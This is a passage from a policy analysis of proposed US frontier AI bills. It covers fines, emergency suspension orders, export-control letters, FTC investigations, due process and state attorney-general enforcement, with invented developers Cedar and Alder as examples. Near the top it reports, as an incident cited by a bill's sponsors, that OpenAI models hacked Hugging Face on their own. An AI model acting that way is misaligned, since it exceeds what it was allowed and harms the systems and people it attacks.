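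A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set higher fines. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face on their own, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office.

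| Violation | Maximum fine per day | Share of OpenAI's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: failing to register | $10,000 | 0.007% |
| FRONTIER Act: breaking reporting or audit rules | $1 million | 0.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: ordinary violation | $2 million | 1.5% |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | $10 million | 7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: defying a shutdown order | $20 million | 15% |

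Suppose a company of OpenAI's size has promised in its safety framework to run a 30-day test before releasing a model that would bring in $20 million a day. Skipping the test would earn it $600 million, and the fine for one violation over those 30 days would be at most $30 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught. The fine should work better for paperwork such as incident reports, which cost so little to file that even a small chance of a $1 million fine is a good reason to file them on time.

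The same fine could ruin a small company. Alder, the invented developer with heavy spending and few sales, earned $40 million over three years, or about $37,000 a day. The maximum fine is 27 times that. A judge could impose a smaller fine, but the bill lists no factors for setting the amount.

The online post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For OpenAI this would be $50 million a day, so skipping the 30-day test would cost it up to $1.5 billion. Alder's fine would still be $1 million a day.

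The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its list of violations for which very large developers can be fined includes subsection (k) of the auditing rules, which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, but omits subsection (l), which requires companies to keep assessment records for five years. If the list is read literally, a company could destroy those records without facing this fine.

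### Ordering a company to fix its safeguards

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that defies one is in contempt of court, and a judge can keep raising the fines until it obeys. An injunction can therefore make a company comply when a capped fine doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General seek injunctions to enforce its reporting and audit rules.

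But the bill doesn't directly require Cedar's safeguards to be adequate. Cedar has to hire a licensed private auditor (an IVO), give it access, and describe what it has done or intends to do about the auditor's recommendations. If Cedar truthfully replied that it intended to do very little, a court would probably have no rule to enforce against it.

The Under Secretary, who sets the minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks, might be able to get around this by requiring every framework to include a promise to carry out the auditor's recommendations by a deadline. These developers must follow their own frameworks, so a court could order a company that missed the deadline to comply. Companies would probably challenge such a requirement as going beyond what Congress intended.

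The June draft included a stronger power to block dangerous products than the July bill does. According to the Washington Examiner article on independent verification, the draft let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product if an auditor found it too dangerous to release. The July bill gives the equivalent power to the Commerce Secretary and limits it to cases of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the bill the government can "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

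Representative Trahan's November revisions would add corrective orders. If Cedar's auditor reported on 1 March that a simple trick got past the biology filters, an official could order Cedar to fix them by 1 April while the model stayed on the market.

An official who can order a company to fix a model would probably act sooner than one who can only suspend it. For a company of OpenAI's size, a 45-day suspension could cost as much as $6.2 billion in revenue if all its sales depended on the model. Few officials would suspend a model over a weakness that might never matter, but many would order the company to add a filter costing $10 million.

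If a corrective order specifies the fix, officials may choose the wrong one, and a company that installed it could then blame the government for any harm. An order could instead set a result, such as stopping a given share of attacks in an agreed test, and leave the method to the people who know the model best.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, calls this a "unique provision".

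The order can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could stop Cedar from offering its model to anonymous users, or allow the model to be used only with certain filters running.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order must describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting it and, if the problem can be fixed, how the company could fix it. The order takes effect when the company receives it.

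A final order needs a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. The table shows how the process might go for Cedar if everyone used nearly all the time allowed.

| Day | Event | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cedar receives a provisional order and takes its model offline | Takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congressional committees have a copy | Within 3 days |
| 10 | Cedar applies for a hearing | Within 10 days |
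| 40 | The Secretary rules against Cedar | Within 30 days of the application |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on day 45 |
| 45 | Cedar sues in federal court in Washington, D.C. | Suing doesn't suspend the order |
| 55 | The court sets a timetable | Within 10 days |
| 134 | The final order lapses | After 90 days, unless renewed on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" and give Cedar all the information behind the order. But the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the same department would accuse Cedar and judge it. Courts generally couldn't review the order until it became final. After that, a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not just because the judge preferred Cedar's view of the science.

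Cedar could end the order fastest by fixing the problem and applying to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if Cedar has met the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. If Cedar installed better filters and applied on day 5, it would have an answer by day 19.

The rules on technical evidence give the Secretary an incentive not to publish assessment methods. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment that applies any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but a Secretary who had published none wouldn't have to prepare an assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, who is supposed to have the expertise, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

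Anyone bound by an emergency order who violates it would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. A successful model might earn more than that, since one that brought in 8% of OpenAI's revenue would make about $11 million a day. A person who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. This is likely to matter more than the fine, because an executive might spend the company's money on fines, but few would risk prison to launch a product.

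### Modified models and their successors

Section 8 extends an order to any model made by modifying the original's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. Such modifications include fine-tuning, merging the model with another, and compressing it by pruning or quantization (storing its numbers less precisely). Without this rule, Cedar could make a small change to a suspended model, rename it and release it again.

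By default, an order would also cover any model "developed after service of the order" and trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This is meant to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one. But developers often use one model's answers to help train the next, so the rule might delay Cedar's next model even if it had much better safeguards. The Secretary could exempt that model in the order. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that was still being trained when the order was served.

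An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. It would not bind someone who had already downloaded an open model's weights and was working independently, so, like revoking a licence, it could not recall published weights.

### Refusing a release

The strictest power is to keep a model off the market before anyone outside the company has used it. Section 8 would allow this only if the risk were imminent. Several other proposals would set a lower threshold.

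The Senate draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were running the talks, according to Stan's account of a Reuters report. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to have to work with government experts.

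The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability × size of harm

A duty of care based on this formula would require Cedar to buy the $10 million filter that the FRONTIER Act's standard for auditors would let it skip. But courts normally apply the formula after someone has been hurt, so a company deciding whether to launch would have to guess what a judge would later think reasonable.

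The SAFE AI Act outline would also give the government emergency authority, and the discussion draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a model after government tests. OpenAI's June blueprint is milder. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI couldn't block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's testing capacity. If five companies each released four models a year, and each model took a team of testers six weeks, three teams could just about keep up, as long as the companies didn't all launch in the same month.

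### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework under which the government could block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). In November its chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training as well as risky releases.

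The newest idea would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If regulators could block the training of a model, they could prevent some dangers that they couldn't prevent by blocking its release. For example, a company may use a model to help design its successor without ever selling it. But regulators would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet, with much less evidence than they could get by testing a finished one.

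The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December) reported that the Trump adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The companies that asked for licensing in 2023 were also suspected of wanting rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. The leading companies would also supply many of the experts who wrote and applied those rules.

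The objection is strongest against requirements with a high fixed cost. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue and more than Alder earned in three years. Exempting smaller developers would address much of the objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

The objection is weaker against the speed limit. A 90-day wait could shorten a leading company's lead over any foreign competitor outside the law's reach by three months, so it would be an odd request from a company trying to stay ahead. A company that wanted a regulator it could control would also have little reason to want that regulator to have the power to stop training, unless it expected favourable treatment. Anthropic had no grounds to expect that from the present administration, which had cut off access to two of its models in June.

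Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. This could mean that fierce competitors share a real worry, or that the largest companies share an interest in rules that suit them. Congress can judge each requirement by whom it burdens and whether it reduces risk, without deciding which explanation is right. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) suggests that the question of AI guardrails could become pressing in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

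### What export law allowed in June

The government has already stopped frontier models without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

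Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). In the letter, Commerce also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

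The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

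The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence. That rule covers users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who sends Fable a prompt gets back an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay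 responds that the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct its source code.

Section 8 would have given Anthropic a fairer process, including a description of the danger and any available fix, and access to the government's evidence at a hearing. But a provisional order can last 45 days, and the June restrictions lasted 18, so under the FRONTIER Act Anthropic could have lost the same 18 days of sales without a court considering whether the danger was real.

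The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any attempt to do so another way. This might not prevent another June letter, because an administration could give a different reason, such as military intelligence. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify when export law applies to online access to a model.

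Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thought the episode strengthened the case for Congress to act. Companies that fear arbitrary orders and people who fear dangerous models both have reason to want a statute, though they would want different things in it.

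### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is using a much older law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

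If a company told customers that it tested every model for biological risks and then skipped the tests, the FTC could call that a deceptive business practice. The agency can therefore already do part of a compliance audit, and it can demand documents and question executives under oath.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. The case normally ends in an order, often lasting 20 years, and the company faces fines of roughly $50,000 per violation if it breaks the order. The order's terms can still be severe, as they were for Rite Aid.

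Like a compliance audit, this kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. If a law required the tests, a company couldn't avoid them by making no promises.

### Due process and free speech

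The Constitution normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface mine immediately, partly because the owner could get a quick review afterwards, with an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days. Cedar might wait 30 days for a decision after applying for a hearing, or 14 days if it applied to have the order lifted. Congress could shorten both periods, though testing a model takes longer than inspecting a mine.

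Free speech is a harder problem. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is like publishing an instruction book. If a court agreed, an order against publication would look like censorship in advance, which American judges rarely allow. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to go to court promptly and prove its case. A bar on court review that can last 45 days would be hard to defend under that rule.

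The bill lets companies go to court at any time to argue that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. But this may not cover a company that accepts the law and argues only that a particular order violates its rights. It would be safer to let a judge hear any constitutional claim immediately.

The government would have a better case against a closed model that answers questions for paying customers, because it could argue that it was regulating a dangerous service, as it does with medicines. An order that stopped such a model from discussing politics would still raise obvious concerns. Section 8 is less open to that abuse, because an official would have to find a risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

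Companies could also object to having to publish reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. They would probably uphold a rule that developers list the tests they ran, but may not uphold one that requires developers to give opinions on a disputed danger.

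### Lawsuits by the people harmed

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed letting private plaintiffs, as well as the oversight body, hold AI companies accountable. The FRONTIER Act creates no right for victims to sue a developer. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims under state law, but they would have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. If attackers used a model to start a pandemic, it might be impossible to show that they had needed the model's help.

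A private right to sue matters most when officials don't act, because they are too busy or because the President doesn't want to offend the company. Illinois has had a strong one since 2008. People there can sue a company that collects their face or fingerprint data without consent, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in one such case, over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

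The Illinois law also shows how private lawsuits can expose companies to excessive damages. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every fingerprint scan could be a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scans of about 9,500 employees. The legislature amended the law the next year so that each person could generally recover only once. A federal AI law with a private right to sue would need a similar limit from the start.

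Private lawsuits suit facial recognition better than frontier models. A man arrested because of a false match knows he has been harmed and can sue. But when a developer fails to test for biological risks, nobody in particular is harmed. Plaintiffs in federal court generally need a concrete injury, so private lawsuits would do little to enforce audit and reporting requirements before a disaster.

The threat of lawsuits might still make a company more careful. Khan argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint their force. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, instead proposed a bill that would protect a model from state-law liability for a category of risk, such as cybersecurity, if it met CAISI's best practices for that risk.

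Liccardo's plan would give companies a strong reason to meet the standard, and CAISI could raise it as practices improved. But if CAISI approved a model that later caused a disaster, the victims might have nobody to sue. One compromise is to treat CAISI's approval as evidence that the company had been careful, and let victims try to prove otherwise. The company would still benefit from meeting the standard, and it would have a reason to fix dangers CAISI had missed.

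## How state attorneys general would share enforcement

Only government officials could sue a company under the FRONTIER Act for skipping an audit or concealing the theft of a model. State attorneys general would have to sign up before they could sue, and a federal case over the same violation would take priority over theirs.

### Why Congress lets states enforce federal law

Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general before they proposed shared enforcement in 2023. Blumenthal was Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and in 2010 he brought the first state lawsuit under the federal health privacy law, against Health Net, an insurer that had lost a hard drive full of patients' records. Hawley investigated Google and Facebook as Missouri's attorney general.

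Concurrent enforcement adds enforcers without adding federal staff. Suppose 20 states sign up, and each has a one-in-ten chance of pursuing a given violation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower, because the states would rely on the same reports and might all miss the same things. More enforcers make a fine more likely but not larger, and some of the bill's fines are much smaller than the profit from breaking the rule.

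States can also act when a federal agency stops. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Capital One, alleging that it had cost savers more than $2 billion in interest. The bureau's new leadership dropped the case six weeks later, and in May New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts. The June draft shared enforcement with the states so that the federal government wouldn't be "a single point of failure", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

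Local knowledge is a weaker reason for state enforcement with frontier AI than in most consumer cases. An attorney general's office may well hear from a shopper whom a face-matching system wrongly accused, but it is unlikely to hear about a missing biology filter at an AI laboratory in another state. The states would depend almost entirely on what frontier AI companies and their auditors report.

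In *State Enforcement of Federal Law* (2011), the legal scholar Margaret Lemos argued that enforcing federal law gives states a form of power distinct from both federal enforcement and ordinary state regulation. A state can pursue violations more vigorously than the federal government does and press its own reading of a federal law in court, even where Congress has displaced the state's own rules.

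### Signing up for the reports

Any state attorney general can sue under the children's privacy law, but under the FRONTIER Act, only those who have opted in to receive confidential reports can sue. The Act has two separate opt-ins.

A state that opts in under section 4 receives companies' incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use. It can also sue companies that fail to publish a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor, register, or report an incident. A state that opts in under section 5 receives assessments by licensed private auditors (IVOs) and any violations those auditors choose to refer, and it can sue the very large developers that must have these assessments. To get all these powers, a state would have to opt in under both sections.

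A gap in the U.S. House text could stop states from opting in at all. States opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write regulations on opting in, and it sets no deadline. Three other sets of regulations are compulsory and due within 180 days. An Under Secretary who didn't want states involved could leave the optional ones unwritten. A state might persuade a court that a letter was enough to opt in, but it would have to win that argument before it could bring its first case. Congress could prevent this by making the regulations compulsory, or by letting states opt in by letter until the regulations exist.

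It is also unclear whether states would receive the full IVO assessments or only the redacted versions. Four provisions bear on the question:

- Section 5(k) lets states opt in to receive reports "pursuant to" the subsections under which an IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary.
- Section 5(j)(1)(B) has the company send states a redacted copy.
- Section 5(j)(2) lets states complain that a redaction is too broad.
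- Section 5(n) gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, and doesn't mention states.

The best way to reconcile the provisions is probably to read them as giving states the full report but not the material behind it. A company would argue from section 5(n) that Congress meant to leave states out. But if states could get only the redacted report, which the company has to publish anyway, opting in to receive it would be nearly pointless. The bill also provides for "secure transmission" to the states, which a public document would not need. Representative Trahan's office described the June draft as giving states all non-public information from audits and verification, but did not address the point in its summary of the July bill.

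If states receive full reports, they will have to keep them secret. The bill exempts only the federal copies from freedom of information requests, and state offices have their own public records laws. Many of those laws protect trade secrets and investigation files, though the details vary. If perhaps 30 offices held a report explaining how to get past a company's biology filters, a disclosure by any one of them could make it public. The incident reports that states can receive also seem to include confidential tips from the public, which would face the same risk.

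### A case against Cedar

Suppose Cedar, the invented top-tier company, learns on 1 March 2030 that an intruder has copied a model's files. It must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours but waits until 31 March, 27 days late. It also refuses for ten days to show its IVO the security logs, and the IVO refers the refusal to every state that has opted in. Ohio has opted in under both sections and decides to sue.

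Ohio can ask for the same fines and injunctions as the US Attorney General. Fines can reach $1 million a day, so Cedar could owe up to $27 million for the late report and $10 million for the withheld logs. The bill doesn't specify who keeps the money. If it had to go to the US Treasury, Ohio would pay for the case and receive none of the money.

Before filing, Ohio must send the US Attorney General written notice and a copy of its complaint. Because the late report falls under section 4, the Under Secretary gets a copy too. There is no waiting period, so Ohio could file the same day it sends the notice. If advance notice isn't feasible, it can send the notice when it files.

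What happens next depends on the US Attorney General:

| Federal action | Effect on Ohio's case |
|---|---|
| None | Ohio carries on alone |
| Intervenes in Ohio's case | Ohio carries on, but federal lawyers can argue any point and seek to appeal |
| Had already sued Cedar over the late report | Ohio can't sue over the late report until the federal case ends, but can sue over the logs |
| Sues over the late report after Ohio has filed | The court pauses Ohio's claim about the late report, and the claim about the logs continues |
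| Sues over both after Ohio has filed | The court pauses Ohio's whole case under the act |

Suppose Ohio sues Cedar on 1 June 2030 and the US Attorney General sues over both violations on 1 July, which pauses Ohio's case. On 1 September 2031 a judge dismisses the federal case because the government brought it in the wrong court. Ohio can then resume, because the dismissal isn't a ruling on the merits (whether Cedar broke the law). But its case has been paused for 14 months, and some of the Cedar employees it wanted to question may have left.

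Ohio would be worse off if the federal government had sued first. It couldn't file its own case while the federal one was pending. Federal law normally allows only five years to sue for a fine, and the bill doesn't pause that limit while the federal case is pending. If the federal case lasted until April 2035 and then failed on a technicality, Ohio could be too late to seek a fine. A state that knows about a violation therefore has good reason to file early and let the court pause its case.

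Section 4(j)(3)(D) is meant to stop states from filing during a federal case, but it cites the wrong subparagraph. It applies when the US Attorney General has sued "under subparagraph (A)", which covers lawsuits by state attorneys general. Read literally, the rule would never apply, and Ohio could sue over the late report while a federal case was pending. The matching rule in section 5 refers correctly to the federal lawsuit. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, though Ohio and Cedar might spend months arguing about it.

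Cedar could also argue that Ohio has no right to sue in federal court. A late report to a federal office may not have caused anyone in Ohio the concrete injury that a federal lawsuit generally requires. The children's privacy law deals with this partly by letting a state sue only when a violation affects or threatens its residents' interests, but the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The bill doesn't require states to sue in federal court, so Ohio could try its own courts, where the federal rule on injury doesn't apply.

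### Whether Washington could freeze a state case

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warned that under the June draft, the federal government could freeze and override any state lawsuit. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft would also let those companies "shape enforcement through the courts".

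Under the July text, the warning that the federal government could freeze state cases is mostly right. The US Attorney General can pause Ohio's case only by filing a federal lawsuit, and only for the violations that lawsuit covers. Sending a letter or intervening in Ohio's case doesn't pause it. But filing the lawsuit takes little work, since Ohio's complaint already sets out the facts, and the pause lasts as long as the federal case does, even if federal lawyers barely work on it.

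Trahan's office named the Clean Air Act as an example of the shared approach it had in mind. Under that act, a government case blocks a private citizen's suit against a polluter only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" its case. The FRONTIER Act has no such test for when a federal case blocks a state's. Adding one would let a judge restart Ohio's case if the federal one stalled.

Whether the federal case could override a state's depends on how the federal case ends. The pause ends if a court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits", but the bill doesn't say what happens to Ohio's claim if there is such a resolution. Cedar would argue that Ohio can no longer pursue its claim, which would clearly be reasonable after a full trial. But a plaintiff can also drop a case "with prejudice", giving up the right to bring it again, and courts ordinarily treat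 that as a decision on the merits. A US Attorney General friendly to the company could sue Cedar and drop the case with prejudice later the same week, and Cedar would then argue that Ohio had lost.

Ohio could reasonably reply that no judge had looked at the evidence, and a court might well agree. But the example is realistic, since the CFPB dropped its case against Capital One with prejudice. Congress could settle the matter by specifying that only a judgment after a contested hearing, or a settlement that a judge has approved after hearing from the state, can end a state's claim.

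### Three older laws

The FRONTIER Act's rules on notice and intervention closely follow those in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts how websites collect information from children under 13. In 2009, Congress gave states a similar power to enforce federal health privacy law. Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets them enforce federal consumer finance law.

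| Law | Notice goes to | If the federal case comes first | If the state case comes first | What a state can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | FTC | State can't sue the same company over the same rule | State case continues | Injunctions, compensation for residents |
| Health privacy law | Health department | State can't sue over the same violation | State case continues | Injunctions, up to $25,000 a year for each kind of violation |
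| Section 1042 | CFPB and any bank regulator involved | State can still sue | State case continues | Injunctions, refunds, daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General | State can't sue over the same violation | Court pauses the state case | Injunctions, daily fines |

All four laws let the federal enforcer intervene in a state's case. Section 1042 also lets the CFPB move the case from state to federal court. In 2022 the bureau published guidance confirming that states could sue a company while the bureau had its own case against it. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute didn't change.

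None of the three older laws has the FRONTIER Act's automatic pause. If Congress copied COPPA exactly, Ohio's case against Cedar would continue alongside the federal one, though a judge could combine the two or pause one.

COPPA also lets a state recover compensation for its residents, while the FRONTIER Act lets states seek only fines and orders. A plan from Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further than either. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it would let federal and state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs, sue AI developers over harm from defective design or a failure to warn.

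States have used these powers sparingly. There is no complete official list of cases, but states have brought or settled at least 12 under COPPA since it took effect in 2000, at least 20 under the health privacy law since 2009, and at least 10 under section 1042 since 2011. Some of these cases involved many states. In 2023, for example, 33 states jointly sued Meta, partly under COPPA.

The health privacy law has the lowest payments of the three but apparently the most cases. This is probably in part because hospitals and insurers have to disclose data breaches, which alerts attorneys general to likely violations. If so, the confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act may do more to produce state cases than the size of its fines. At the rate of the health cases, a little more than one a year, companies would face few state lawsuits, and states would be a useful backup to federal enforcement rather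 than a replacement for it.

### What attorneys general do under their own laws

Texas has collected far more under its own biometric law than any state has under these federal laws. Since 2009 the law has barred companies from capturing people's faces, voiceprints or fingerprints for commercial purposes without telling them and getting their consent. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

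Nobody used the law for 13 years, until the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in February 2022 over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. Meta had announced a few months earlier that it was shutting the system down. In July 2024 it agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

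At the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum fine of $1 million a day, one violation would have to last nearly four years to cost a company as much as Meta paid. The federal fine grows only with the length of the violation, while the Texas fine can grow with the number of people whose faces a company captured. The Texas law's 13 years of disuse are also a warning that such a law has no effect until an attorney general chooses to enforce it.

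Attorneys general can also check companies' claims about AI. In 2024 Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figure was probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises. A compliance auditor would do similar work, but would check the company against its safety framework instead of its advertising.

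Charity law has given Delaware and California more say over a frontier developer than any federal official has by statute. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object, because a nonprofit controlled the company. Delaware's conditions included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release, which is a stronger requirement than any an IVO could impose under the FRONTIER Act. But Delaware could impose this condition only because of OpenAI's unusual history, and couldn't have asked the same of Google.

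Most state action on AI has concerned harm to ordinary users, particularly children. In December 2025 about 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies and asked them, among other things, to let independent auditors check their chatbots for answers that flatter users or feed their delusions, though the letter couldn't compel an audit. In January 2026 California began investigating xAI after its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of real people, and Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that it had endangered children. Some attorneys general also write rules. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August to implement the state's AI act, which the law firm Proskauer expects to affect many organisations that use AI but have paid little attention to state AI laws.

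General state laws might also let an attorney general avoid the FRONTIER Act's pause, which covers only cases brought under the act. In *Dissenting by Enforcing*, Lehner (2018) proposed that states use their consumer protection statutes to enforce federal rules that an administration neglects. In many states, breaking another law can count as an unfair business practice. If Cedar failed to publish its audit, Ohio could try suing under its own consumer law. Cedar would reply that the act displaces such a claim, and the outcome would depend on how a court read the bill's protection for general state laws.

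Noll (2026), in *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won't*, describes attorneys general using antitrust law to hold corporations accountable when the executive branch doesn't act. Antitrust law might help if two AI companies agreed to weaken their safeguards, but it would probably do little if one company skipped a test.

### Duplication and conflicting rulings

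A company may have to pay twice for one failure. After hackers stole the records of almost 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem, the company paid $16 million to the federal health department in 2018 and about $39.5 million to a group of more than 40 states in 2020. The second payment may have been fair, since the first came to about 20 cents per person. But Anthem dealt with two sets of investigators for years.

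The FRONTIER Act's pause would prevent much of this overlap between federal and state cases, which is the best argument for it, but it wouldn't prevent overlap between states. If 20 states each collected the maximum fine for the same 30-day violation, the total would be $600 million instead of $30 million. The bill refers to "a civil penalty" for each violation, so a court would probably allow only one, but Congress should make that explicit. It could let the first state to file lead the case and allow the others to join.

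Courts in different states may also disagree about what the law requires. For instance, an Ohio court could decide that the undefined term "loss of control" covers a model that attacks the wrong computer during a test, while a Texas court decides that it doesn't. A careful company would then follow the stricter reading everywhere. This is partly what Lemos means by state power, and a critic could fairly call it one state making policy for the rest. The US Attorney General's right to intervene helps, since federal lawyers could argue for the same reading in each case, but a regulation defining "loss of control" would help more.

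In securities, where states enforce their own laws alongside federal ones, the conservative Manhattan Institute think tank objects to elected attorneys general doing "end-runs around federal law" and to New York harming businesses in Georgia. The objection carries less weight against the FRONTIER Act, because a state suing under it would be enforcing a standard that Congress had chosen. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte made this point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describing a single national standard with both federal and state enforcers.

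### Politics, technical staff and hired lawyers

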